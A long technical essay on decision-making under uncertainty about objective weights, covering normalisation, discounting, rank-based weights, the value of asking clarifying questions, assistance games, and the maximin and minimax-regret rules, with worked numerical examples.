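Nobody would choose (0, 5), because B dominates it. But it is the worst option under 4-to-1 and not under 1-to-4. If the weights sum to one before any rescaling, adding (0, 5) widens the range of scores under 4-to-1 from 6 to 7 and leaves the range under 1-to-4 at 6. Equalising the ranges then means scaling down the 4-to-1 scores, which makes B the best option on average.

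Adding a copy of B changes neither range. It raises the variance under 1-to-4 and lowers it under 4-to-1, so equalising the variances favours A. It also brings the average option closer to the best one under 1-to-4, so equalising that gap favours B. Whether two near-identical options count as one or two often depends only on how someone wrote the list. Equalising the ranges avoids this problem, but then two extreme options determine the scale, however odd they are.

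*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues against the methods earlier writers proposed and for variance, which it describes as the most plausible way to give all theories "equal say". *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting* defends variance against the philosopher Ted Lockhart's principle of equalising ranges. It also discusses whether to measure variance over the options at hand or over every possible option. If every possible option counted, adding (0, 5) to the menu would not change the result, because the calculation would already include it. But the agent would then need to list everything it could conceivably choose and decide how much each option should count.

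Some sensitivity of this kind seems unavoidable. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalisation that yields Pareto-optimal choices depends on irrelevant alternatives, unless it lets one candidate decide everything. Making the weights sum to one doesn't avoid this result, because it relies on reference outcomes such as (10, 10) that need not be available. The author had looked for a principled method with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and writes that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

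A more basic objection to equal say is that if the options differ enormously under one candidate and hardly at all under another, equalising makes both differences count the same. A defender can answer that calling a difference enormous already presupposes a common scale, and that we normalised because nobody could find one. This is a good answer to someone who agrees with Tomasik, but it fails wherever a common unit exists, as one does for the agent who counts lives.

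### Averaging weights or averaging rates

An agent with a settled scale can still average the wrong quantity. Weights often come from a formula with an uncertain parameter, and the average weight usually differs from the weight at the average parameter.

Discounting is the standard case. Benefits at different dates are separate objectives, and a benefit $t$ years away gets a weight of $e^{-rt}$, where $r$ is the yearly discount rate. If rates of 1% and 7% are equally likely, the weight on a benefit 100 years away is either 0.368 or 0.0009, which averages 0.184. The average rate of 4% would give a weight of 0.018, about a tenth as much. The derivation in the previous section supports 0.184, because expected totals depend on average weights.

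The single rate $r_t$ that gives the same weight as the average satisfies

$$e^{-r_t t} = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.01t} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.07t}.$$

The equivalent constant discount rate is 3.6% at 10 years and 1.7% at 100 years. It falls because the 7% case contributes less and less to the average, until almost all of it comes from the 1% case. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) draws the general conclusion in its title. Weitzman was concerned with uncertainty about a fact, the future rate of return on capital, but the same arithmetic applies to someone unsure how much future benefits ought to count.

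The scale matters here too. Weitzman's calculation gives a benefit today a weight of one under both rates. In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that valuing everything at the later date reverses the result. A benefit today then has a weight of $e^{rt}$, so the 7% case dominates the average, and the equivalent single rate rises from 4.4% at 10 years to 6.3% at 100. This is the same reversal as the switch from (2.125, 1) to (1, 2.125).

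An economist can resolve this deadlock by modelling how much an extra unit of consumption today would be worth under each rate, which gives the two cases a common unit. In a simple model of this kind, the rate does decline towards the lowest possible one.

### When only the order of the weights is known

The centroid mentioned earlier, which decision analysts use when a person can only rank the objectives, gives what they call *rank-order centroid weights*. With three objectives, the weightings that sum to one and respect the order form a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If every weighting in the triangle is equally likely, the mean is the average of the corners, (0.611, 0.278, 0.111). With $n$ objectives, the weight on the $k$-th most important is

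$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

This mean also depends on the scale. Suppose the agent instead fixes the largest weight at one and treats all values of the other two between 0 and 1 that fit the ranking as equally likely. The mean is then (1, 2/3, 1/3), which becomes (0.5, 0.333, 0.167) when scaled to sum to one. The rank-sum formula produces the same weights by giving the objectives 3, 2 and 1 points and dividing by the total. Both it and the centroid average over "equally likely" weightings that fit the ranking, and they differ only because they use different scales. The centroid scores an option at (10, 0, 0) above one at (5, 5, 5), by 6.11 to 5, while rank sum gives both a score of 5.

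*A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights* describes a way to test such formulas by simulation, which Barron and Barrett introduced. The simulation generates "true" weights, applies a formula to their order alone, and checks whether the formula leads to the same choice as the true weights. In *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, Barron and Barrett report that the centroid was the most accurate of three formulas, though all three were surprisingly good at finding the best option. They also report that the centroid works when a person can rank only some of the objectives.

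Simulations like these can favour the centroid from the start. If the true weights are drawn evenly from the triangle, the centroid is their average, so one would expect it to do well. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Criteria Rank-Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* compared five formulas using true weights from uniform, normal and exponential distributions, and no formula was always the best. *A Robustness Study* raises the more basic concern that a person's real weights are unknown and may not exist.

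Other formulas fit the weights people have given better than the centroid does. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight formulas against a large sample of these weights. The sum reciprocal formula came closest on average by all four measures. Another, which makes each weight 0.716 times the one above it, did equally well on three of them, and rank sum generally came next. With three objectives, the fixed ratio gives weights of about (0.45, 0.32, 0.23), which are much more even than the centroid's and rank (5, 5, 5) above (10, 0, 0). A formula that matches the weights people state may not lead them to good decisions, but one that puts 0.61 on the top objective, as the centroid does, when people typically put less there will tend to favour lopsided options.

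*Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated judgements that were right on average but contained random errors. Under some conditions, asking for the ratios between weights led to better decisions than asking only for their order.

### Counting ranks instead of averaging

*Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* finds the weightings that would make each option the best, rather than reducing the candidate weightings to a mean. An option's *acceptability index* measures how large its set of such weightings is, and its central weighting is a typical member of that set. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) proposed the method in *SMAA* for groups of decision makers who need not state their preferences. *SMAA-2* extended it from first place to every rank. If every value of $w$, the weight on the first objective, is equally likely, the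 results for the basic menu are as follows.

| Option | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| B (0, 10) | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| C (4, 4) | 0% | 80% | 20% |

A's central weighting is (0.75, 0.25), the average of those that put it first. C has no central weighting because it is unsupported, meaning that no weighting puts it first. But C comes last half as often as A or B, which can't be seen from the mean weighting of (0.5, 0.5). Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst available option could therefore use the table to argue for C, although that is a different aim from maximising the expected total. If D took C's place, it would come first in 20% of cases, second in 80% and never last.

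IMI PROTECT, a European project on the safety of medicines, reports in *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)* that it tried the method on the benefits and risks of the drugs rimonabant, telithromycin and warfarin. It describes the ranks as simple to interpret, but says the calculations require more mathematical and computing knowledge.

Multiplying a candidate weighting by a positive number cannot change these percentages, because each weighting contributes only a ranking. If 4-to-1 and 1-to-4 are the only candidates, C comes second under both, however each is scaled. Rankings omit margins, so an option gets as much credit for a narrow win as for a large one.

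The percentages still depend on the units when the agent treats every $w$ as equally likely. If we record the first objective in units a tenth the size and again spread the probability evenly over weights that sum to one, A comes first in 91% of cases instead of 50%, and C still comes first in 0%.

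## Learning about the weights before acting

So far the agent has had to choose using its current beliefs about the weights. Often it can learn more first, by asking the person it serves, watching what that person does, or thinking harder about its own values. The spread of its beliefs didn't affect how it ranked the options, but it does affect how much learning more is worth.

Suppose an agent faces the basic menu and every value of $w$, the weight on the first objective, is equally likely. If the agent has to act now, it picks A or B and expects a total of 5. If it can learn $w$ first, it picks A when $w$ is above one half and B when $w$ is below. Its total is then the larger of $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, which averages 7.5. Learning $w$ is worth 2.5 points, so the agent should wait or ask if doing so loses fewer points than that.

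The original derivation does not cover this plan, because it assumed that what an option delivers does not depend on the weights. Write $w_i$ for the weight on objective $i$ and $X_i$ for the score that a plan achieves on it. If both can vary, the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i X_i\Big] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i]\,\mathbb{E}[X_i] + \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, X_i).$$

The *covariance* of $w_i$ and $X_i$ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when a plan tends to score well on an objective in the cases where that objective matters most.

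Learning $w$ and then choosing is worth 7.5 on average. This plan delivers (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) the other half, so its average vector is (5, 5), which is worth 5 under the mean weighting, no more than A. The remaining 2.5 comes from the covariance between weights and scores. When the plan scores 10 on the first objective, the weight on that objective averages 0.75, so the average product of weight and score is 0.5 × 0.75 × 10 = 3.75. The product of their averages is 2.5, so the covariance is 1.25. The second objective adds another 1.25.

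Agents with the same mean weighting can therefore place very different values on the same information.

| Beliefs about $w$ | Acting now | Learning $w$ first | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Removing C from the menu would not change any of these numbers. However much or little the agent learns, it maximises the total under its updated mean weighting, so it never chooses C.

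Replacing C with D (6, 6) does reduce the value of learning the weights, because D is a good compromise. In the second row, acting now would then yield 6 and learning first would yield 7.6, so learning would add only 1.6.

### Which questions are worth asking

The agent does not need to know $w$ exactly. If it asks only whether $w$ is above one half, the updated mean is 0.75 or 0.25, and the agent still expects 7.5. Asking instead whether $w$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75 also removes one bit of uncertainty by the usual measure, because yes and no are again equally likely. But the mean stays at 0.5 whatever the answer, so this question is worth nothing to the agent.

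*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no positive information value if the answer changes neither the agent's beliefs nor the value of its later actions. With linear weights, an answer can change the agent's beliefs considerably and still be useless. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares asking to improve the answer with asking to reduce uncertainty, using language models that answer ambiguous questions. Its method, REVOIR, asks for clarification only when the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the burden of asking. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, two alternatives that aimed to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

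Free information about the weights cannot lower the expected total. On the basic menu, the best available total at a mean weight $\bar{w}$ is the largest of $10\bar{w}$, $10(1-\bar{w})$ and 4. This total forms a V when plotted against $\bar{w}$, and the average height of points on a V is never below the V's height at their average position. The agent's possible updated means average to its present mean, so it expects to do at least as well after learning as before.

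*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) credits the general theorem to I. J. Good, who proved it in 1967 for evidence about the world. The theorem extends to weights if the agent treats the true weighting as one more unknown fact, much as Cyert and DeGroot did in the 1970s. It has exceptions, such as when information makes an agent worse off because other people respond to the agent having it.

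When asking a question carries a penalty, *Value of Information* (2026) has the agent ask the question whose value most exceeds its penalty, and act once no question's value exceeds its penalty. The most any question could be worth is the average amount by which the agent's current choice falls short of the best one. An agent about to choose A loses nothing if $w$ turns out to be above one half and loses 5 on average if it is below, so this amount is again 2.5. *Act or Clarify* (2026) uses the same quantity to explain when people ask for clarification.

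All of these calculations need probabilities for the weightings. For an agent that has none, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the kind of feedback that reduces error the most in the worst case.

Inquiry can also change the options. London and Mohseni consider an agent that looks more closely at what an option involves. Suppose C stands for splitting a budget, and scores (4, 4) because the agent is equally likely to get a good split at (7, 7) or a bad one at (1, 1). Once the agent can tell them apart, it can choose the good split, which beats A and B at equal weights. They prove that examining a top-ranked option has positive expected value if doing so uses no resources and might reveal versions of the option that differ in value. It may uncover an option that is best on every objective, in which case the weights no longer matter.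 Someone who favours C benefits only if C's description covers a better, more specific option.

### Choosing C to keep options open

An agent can also take C temporarily. Suppose choosing A or B is final, but an agent that takes C will later learn whether $w$ is above one half and can then swap C for (9, 0) or (0, 9).

| Plan | Result if $w$ is above 0.5 | Result if $w$ is below 0.5 | Average vector | Expected total |
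|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 5 |
| Take B | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 5 |
| Take C and keep it | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 |
| Take C, then swap | (9, 0) | (0, 9) | (4.5, 4.5) | 6.75 |

The agent takes C, intending to swap. Someone who saw only this first move would think the agent had chosen an unsupported option. So would someone who recorded only the plan's average vector, (4.5, 4.5), which lies on the origin's side of the line from A to B. Both would miss the covariance, which adds 2.25 points.

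The plan turns out to be supported if we list its scores separately for each piece of evidence. Taking C and then swapping gives (9, 0, 0, 9), where the first two entries are the scores if $w$ is above one half and the last two are the scores if it is below. The expected total gives these entries weights of 0.375, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. Each of these is the probability of the evidence, 0.5, multiplied by an updated mean weight of 0.75 or 0.25. In general, suppose evidence $e$ has probability $P(e)$ and leads to the mean weighting $\bar{\mathbf{w}}_e$. A plan $\pi$ that ends in the option $\pi(e)$ is then worth

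$$\sum_e P(e)\,\bar{\mathbf{w}}_e\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi(e)).$$

This is a linear weighting of a longer list of scores, so the winning plan is supported among whole plans. The uncertainty still reduces to one linear weighting, but we can use that weighting only to rank whole plans, not to judge a first move on its own.

Whether to take C depends on how likely the agent is to learn something. If the evidence arrives with probability $q$, and otherwise the agent has to swap blindly for an expected 4.5, the plan is worth $4.5 + 2.25q$, which is more than 5 only if $q$ is above about 22%. Someone who defends C as a way of keeping options open therefore has to say what they expect to learn, and has no reason to keep C once they have learned it.

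*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) applies similar reasoning to an artificial agent that is unsure of its reward function. The agent should collect what reward it can now while staying able to pursue any candidate reward later. Penalising every high-impact plan would make it too cautious, so the paper proposes that it start such plans but pause before any step that closes off valuable options. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) similarly suggests defining a negative side effect as a loss of potential value under the unknown true reward.

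### From watching an expert to assisting a person

One way to learn the weights is to watch someone who knows them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an expert's rewards from their behaviour, but the same behaviour often fits several reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), therefore assigned a probability to each candidate function. They assumed that the expert chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value and $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the expert's skill, so better actions are more likely. Each observed action then raises the probability of the reward functions under which it is a good choice.

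They proved that an agent with these beliefs should follow the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function, the result that *Supervised Reward Inference* later adapted. It holds because a fixed policy's long-run values are linear in the rewards:

$$\mathbf{V} = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}\mathbf{R},$$

where $\mathbf{R}$ lists the reward in each state, $T$ contains the probabilities of moving between states, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

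The theorem is stated for a family of ways to combine a policy's shortfalls across states, but the proof works only when they are added up. If the loss is instead the largest shortfall in any state, a different policy can be better, because it then matters whether the shortfalls occur together. The theorem also applies to an agent that has finished learning, so it does not account for any value in finding out more.

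*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows the reward function. The robot therefore has a reason to learn the function and the person has a reason to teach it, even though neither learning nor teaching is an explicit goal.

In their example, the person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Making 50 of each is supported, like D, because it is best when the mean of $\theta$ is between about 0.44 and 0.56.

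Suppose each paperclip is worth $\theta = 0.52$. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot took this to mean that paperclips matter more, it might make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each item, worth 1 in total, and the robot infers that the two matter about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Once the robot is acting alone and can learn nothing more, it maximises the mean reward, as in the 2007 theorem.

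Recent work keeps this rule for the final choice and has mostly improved the learning. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report that earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. They trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant reduced the number of actions a simulated person needed from about 200 to 158 and built 27% of the house itself. Real players also needed fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

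Learning can still fail if the agent misreads the evidence. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. Placing the next block at the side is the only good move for the first shape, but one of two good moves for the second. The robot assumes that the person acts like an expert working alone. If it initially assigns probability $b$ to the first shape, seeing the side move raises that probability to at most $2b/(1+b)$. When $b$ is below one third, the new probability is below one half, so a person who wants the first shape cannot stop the robot from building the second. In the class of games they study, a robot that expects people to choose informative moves can identify the goal after one move.

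People's weights may also change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the person's preferences differ from round to round. They give efficient learning methods that, over many rounds, achieve at least about 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem that most experts think are different, are the same.

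Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on household tasks in which a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The method satisfied 56 to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it needed roughly a fifth as many questions. In their question-answering tests, it also asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, since a reversible action can reveal the same information as a question. They have not yet tested it with real users, and it looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when followed by a second one.

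### Serving people with different beliefs

An agent that serves several people may also have to change their weights over time because they disagree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

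If the robot always shares the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when the cake looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this bet.

Critch's theorem applies to every policy that is Pareto-optimal when each person's prospects are judged by that person's own beliefs. Such a policy must start with some pair of weights and then multiply each person's weight by the probability they assigned to what the robot has observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, and Alice gave the cake a 0.9 probability of looking red while Bob gave it 0.1. If it looks red, their weights become 0.45 and 0.05, and giving Alice the cake scores 13.5, compared with 10 for sharing it. If they had the same beliefs, both weights would be multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio would never change.

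Critch also proves that every policy with fixed weights is worse than the bet for at least one of the two. A fixed weighting that always gives Alice the cake is still Pareto-optimal, because any change that helps Bob makes her worse off. But both prefer the bet to a fixed weighting that always shares the cake, so that weighting is not Pareto-optimal.

Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), tested the idea on a simulated frozen lake. The first principal (a person the agent serves) believed that every move would succeed, the second believed that one in five would fail, and each wanted the agent to reach a different goal. The agent started towards the second principal's goal. Each successful move multiplied that principal's relative weight by 0.8, and after eight in a row the agent turned towards the first principal's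 goal. On a slippery lake, a single failed move reduced the first principal's weight to zero.

Mathematically, the agent behaves as if either one person's beliefs and values were both correct or the other's were, and it did not know which. Evidence for a person's beliefs then also counts as evidence for that person's values. Critch calls this a fiction and notes that many would say it confuses "is" with "ought". By contrast, an agent unsure of its own weights has no reason to give an objective more weight because the person who cares about it correctly predicted the colour of a cake.

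The bet's benefit to Alice and Bob is also doubtful. The bet gives them 30 in total, whatever the true chance of red, while sharing gives them 40. They both expect to gain only because they disagree, and at least one must be wrong. People who noticed this might revise their beliefs instead of betting. Critch assumes that they have already taken each other's views into account and still disagree.

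## Choosing for the worst case over the weights

An agent can run out of questions to ask and still have several weightings that it cannot rule out or assign probabilities to. Without probabilities it cannot compute a mean weighting, but it can work out the lowest value each option would have under any of the remaining weightings.

*Maximin over weights* ranks options by that figure. Call a weighting *admissible* if the agent cannot rule it out, and let $W$ be the set of admissible weightings. The lowest total that an option gets anywhere in $W$ is the total it guarantees, and the agent takes the option that guarantees the most:

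$$\max_{x}\ \min_{\mathbf{w}\in W}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(x).$$

*Robust and Stochastically Weighted Multiobjective Optimization Models and Reformulations* applies the rule to decisions that involve several experts. It uses costs instead of scores, so the rule selects the decision whose highest weighted cost over a region of weightings is as low as possible.

If every weighting that sums to one is admissible, an option's total is a weighted average of its scores, and it is lowest when all the weight is on the lowest score. That worst-case total is 0 for A and B and 4 for C, so the agent picks C, even though no weighting ranks C first.

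C can win because the rule tests each option against a different weighting. A does worst when only the second objective counts, and B does worst when only the first does. Averaging scores every option under the same mean weighting. If the agent had to settle on a single weighting before choosing, the most pessimistic one would be the *least favourable weighting*, under which the best available total is lowest. On the basic menu that is (0.5, 0.5), where A and B are worth 5 and C loses with 4. (A coin toss between A and B would be worth 5 under every weighting, so the case for C also assumes that the agent cannot use lotteries.)

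Maximin is attractive because it guarantees a minimum value. Someone choosing for a person with unknown priorities can say that C will be worth at least 4 to that person, while neither A nor B offers a similar guarantee. Maximin makes little sense as a forecast, though, because nothing pushes the weights towards the values that hurt the agent most.

Securing this guarantee can mean giving up a lot on one objective, however. Puppe and Schlag (2006) discuss a central objection to maximin, which is that it depends only on the case with the lowest payoffs, however low these are. If every weighting is admissible, C beats an option at (3.9, 1000), because the comparison depends only on the case where the second objective has no weight. The agent gives up 996 points on one objective to gain a tenth of a point on the other. Ruling out the most extreme weightings removes this problem. If the first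 weight cannot exceed 0.99, the option at (3.9, 1000) guarantees about 13.9, far more than C does.

### How wide the range has to be

Now suppose the agent knows that $w$, the weight on the first objective, is within $d$ of 0.5. An option's total is linear in $w$, so its lowest value is at one end of the range. A and B each guarantee $5 - 10d$ and C still guarantees 4, so C wins only if $d$ is above 0.1. An agent that knows $w$ is between 0.42 and 0.58 should pick A or B, even if it is as cautious as the rule allows.

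The range does not have to be centred on 0.5. C guarantees more than A if the range includes some $w$ below 0.4, and more than B if it includes some $w$ above 0.6. No single weighting meets both conditions, so C has the best guarantee only if the agent takes seriously both the possibility that the first objective matters clearly less than the second and the possibility that it matters clearly more.

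In *On Robust Solutions to Multi-Objective Linear Programs*, Ogryczak lets each objective's weight range from zero to $1+\Delta$ times a central value, as long as all the weights sum to one. In the worst case, the objectives on which the option does worst get the maximum weight and the others get none. Since these maximum weights sum to one and are $1+\Delta$ times their central values, those central values sum to $1/(1+\Delta)$. The worst case is therefore the average over the worst $1/(1+\Delta)$ share of the objectives, which Ogryczak calls a *tail mean*.

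For example, with ten objectives and central weights of 0.1, setting $\Delta = 1$ lets each weight double to 0.2. The worst case puts 0.2 on each of the five objectives where an option scores lowest, so its guaranteed total is its average score on those five. The guaranteed total is the ordinary average if $\Delta$ is zero, and the lowest score if $\Delta$ is 9 or more. On the basic menu, with central weights of 0.5, C wins when $\Delta$ is above 0.2, the same condition as before. The average here is over objectives, unlike the tail averages over an agent's beliefs that some theories of risk aversion use.

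If the weights can fall by only a limited fraction, the worst case is a blend of the ordinary average and a tail average. When each weight may rise or fall by up to half, for instance, the blend is half the ordinary average and half the average over the worst half of the objectives. (The theorem that Ogryczak prints for this case gives the tail average too large a share, but a more general theorem later in the same paper gives these proportions.)

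Ogryczak's worked example has two costs to minimise. The efficient plans form a straight line from (2, 6) to (7, 3). With equal weights, (2, 6) is best, at an average cost of 4, but weights of (0.35, 0.65) favour (7, 3).

The balanced plan (4.5, 4.5) has a cost of 4.5 under every weighting. If $\Delta$ is 0.1, no weight can exceed 0.55, so the cost of (2, 6) is at most 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 2 = 4.2, and the cautious agent stays with (2, 6). If $\Delta$ is 0.5, the cap rises to 0.75 and the cost of (2, 6) could be as high as 5, so the agent switches to (4.5, 4.5). The switch happens at $\Delta = 0.25$.

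The balanced plan resembles C but, unlike C, is supported. Every plan on the line costs 4.5 under the weighting (0.375, 0.625), so the balanced plan ties for first place there. The example is a linear problem, and in linear problems every efficient plan is best under some weighting. The agent switches exactly when its range becomes wide enough to include 0.375. An agent certain of (0.375, 0.625) could have made the same choice. Worst-case reasoning therefore does not by itself lead to unsupported options. It leads to C on the basic menu because no option there matches or improves on (5, 5).

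### Minimax regret and the effect of option E

Someone who regards maximin as too gloomy may prefer to ask how much the agent could lose by choosing wrongly. The *regret* of an option $x$ under a weighting is its shortfall from the best total available under that weighting:

$$R(x,\mathbf{w}) = \max_{y}\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(y) - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(x).$$

*Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret, across the admissible weightings, is smallest.

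The largest regret is at a corner of the admissible set, so only the corners need checking. This follows from a result in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, where Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) prove that regret is convex in the weights. Convexity means that the regret at a mixture of two weightings is never above the same mixture of the regrets at each. They use the result to choose a small set of weightings for a robot to plan with in advance. For scores, regret is convex because the best available total is the highest of several straight lines, and subtracting another straight line keeps the curve convex. If every weighting is admissible, each corner puts all the weight on one objective, and the regret there is the shortfall from the best available score on that objective.

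C falls 6 short of the best score on each objective, so its largest regret is 6. A falls 10 short on the second objective and B falls 10 short on the first, so C wins again. If we know only that $w$ is within $d$ of 0.5, C wins when $d$ is above 0.1, as it did under maximin.

We now add option E (-20, 15). It is Pareto-optimal because its second score is the highest on the menu, but it does very badly on the first objective.

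| Option | Regret if only the first objective counts | Regret if only the second counts, without E | Regret if only the second counts, with E | Largest regret without E | Largest regret with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 0 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| B (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| C (4, 4) | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| E (-20, 15) | 30 | – | 0 | – | 30 |

Adding E raises the best score on the second objective from 10 to 15, which adds 5 to every other option's regret there. C's largest regret rises to 11, while B's stays at 10 because its regret on the second objective is still no more than that. The agent therefore switches from C to B. It does not choose E, which has by far the largest regret. Adding E does not change the choice under maximin, because E guarantees only -20 and C still guarantees 4.

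### Is it a fault to depend on the menu?

A rule satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives* if adding an option that the agent does not choose never changes its choice among the others. Minimax regret violates this condition. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which an agent is indifferent between three of its four actions, but removing one of the three makes it strictly prefer one of the other two. Such an agent has no fixed ranking of options, so we can only describe what it would choose from each menu. An agent that follows maximin always has a fixed ranking.

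The practical worry is that whoever writes the menu can steer the choice. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is best in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding another option with suitable costs. In the basic menu, adding E makes the agent choose B, and adding E's mirror image (15, -20) makes it choose A. Adding both makes it choose C again, because C's largest regret is then 11, compared with 15 for A and B.

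The same paper shows more generally that any decision rule based on regrets fails the test unless it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Replacing the largest regret with another summary of the regrets therefore removes the dependence on the menu only if the new rule is equivalent to averaging, which never selects C.

A defender can point out that not every added option has this effect. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that dominated options cannot influence minimax regret, so the rule is immune to decoys, which are options added only to make a similar one look good. The dominated option (0, 5), which disrupted some of the methods for giving every candidate an equal say, leaves every regret on the basic menu unchanged. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on a weaker independence condition from Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice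 correspondences* (2011), under which new options that are never strictly the best cannot change the choice. The condition does not cover E, which is the best option when $w$ is below 0.2. If the agent can rule out values of $w$ below 0.2 and above 0.8, E has no effect and the agent returns to C.

Stoye also suggests treating failures of independence as the behavioural sign that an agent perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty it does not express as probabilities. This is useful for detecting ambiguity in an agent that minimises regret, but it is not a general test, because an agent that follows maximin can perceive just as much ambiguity and never fail independence.

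Maximin's choice can change when every option receives the same bonus, a weakness that minimax regret does not share. Suppose the agent learns that it will receive 10 points on the first objective whatever it does. The options become A (20, 0), B (10, 10) and C (14, 4). The guaranteed totals are now 0, 10 and 4, so maximin switches to B. Minimax regret still selects C, because the bonus raises every option's total equally under any given weighting and so leaves the regrets unchanged. However, the minimax regret choice can depend on options that are not chosen.

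This contrast extends beyond the example. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) compares the conditions that different rules satisfy. The usual argument for expected utility relies on two conditions. The first is that the ranking of options does not depend on the menu. The second is *independence*, which means that mixing two options with the same third one does not change their order. A rule that meets both, along with some less controversial conditions, must maximise expected utility. Maximin meets the first condition but violates independence. Minimax regret satisfies independence if the whole menu is mixed in the same way, but its ranking can change with the menu.

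Whether E should matter therefore depends on what the agent is trying to protect against. An official has a reason to care about shortfalls if they will later answer to people who know the right weights and can see every option that was available. If only the second objective turns out to have mattered, picking C instead of E lost 11 points. But the official would never have taken E, given the risk of -20, and a fair critic would not blame anyone for passing it up. The case for regret is even weaker when the menu has no natural boundary, because the possible shortfalls then depend on how many reckless options somebody thought to list.

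### Euros and cents

Like averaging, both rules need a common scale for the weightings. Wilson's *On the Variation of Max Regret* gives an example with two versions of a product, scored first on reputation and then on profit in euros. One version scores (20, 2) and the other (44, 1). The decision maker has said only that (20, 2) is at least as good as (24, 1), so an extra euro is worth at least four points of reputation.

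If the weights sum to one, the admissible weightings run from (0, 1) to (0.2, 0.8). The largest regret is 4 for (20, 2) and 1 for (44, 1), so minimax regret selects (44, 1). Wilson then records profit in cents. The versions become (20, 200) and (44, 100), and the same stated preference gives weightings from (0, 1) to about (0.96, 0.04). The largest regrets are now about 19 and 100, so minimax regret selects (20, 200) instead. Maximin reverses in the opposite direction, from the high-profit version in euros to the high-reputation version in cents.

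This happens for the same reason that averaging had problems. Rescaling the weights to sum to one after a change of units changes how much is at stake under each weighting. Here it makes the stakes under the profit-only weighting, (0, 1), about 20 times larger relative to those under the other extreme.

The two weightings from the earlier discussion of scales, 4-to-1 and 1-to-4, show why the rules go in opposite directions.

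| Convention | Lowest totals of A, B and C | Maximin picks | Largest regrets of A, B and C | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second weight is one | 2.5, 10, 5 | B | 7.5, 30, 20 | A |
| First weight is one | 10, 2.5, 5 | A | 30, 7.5, 20 | B |
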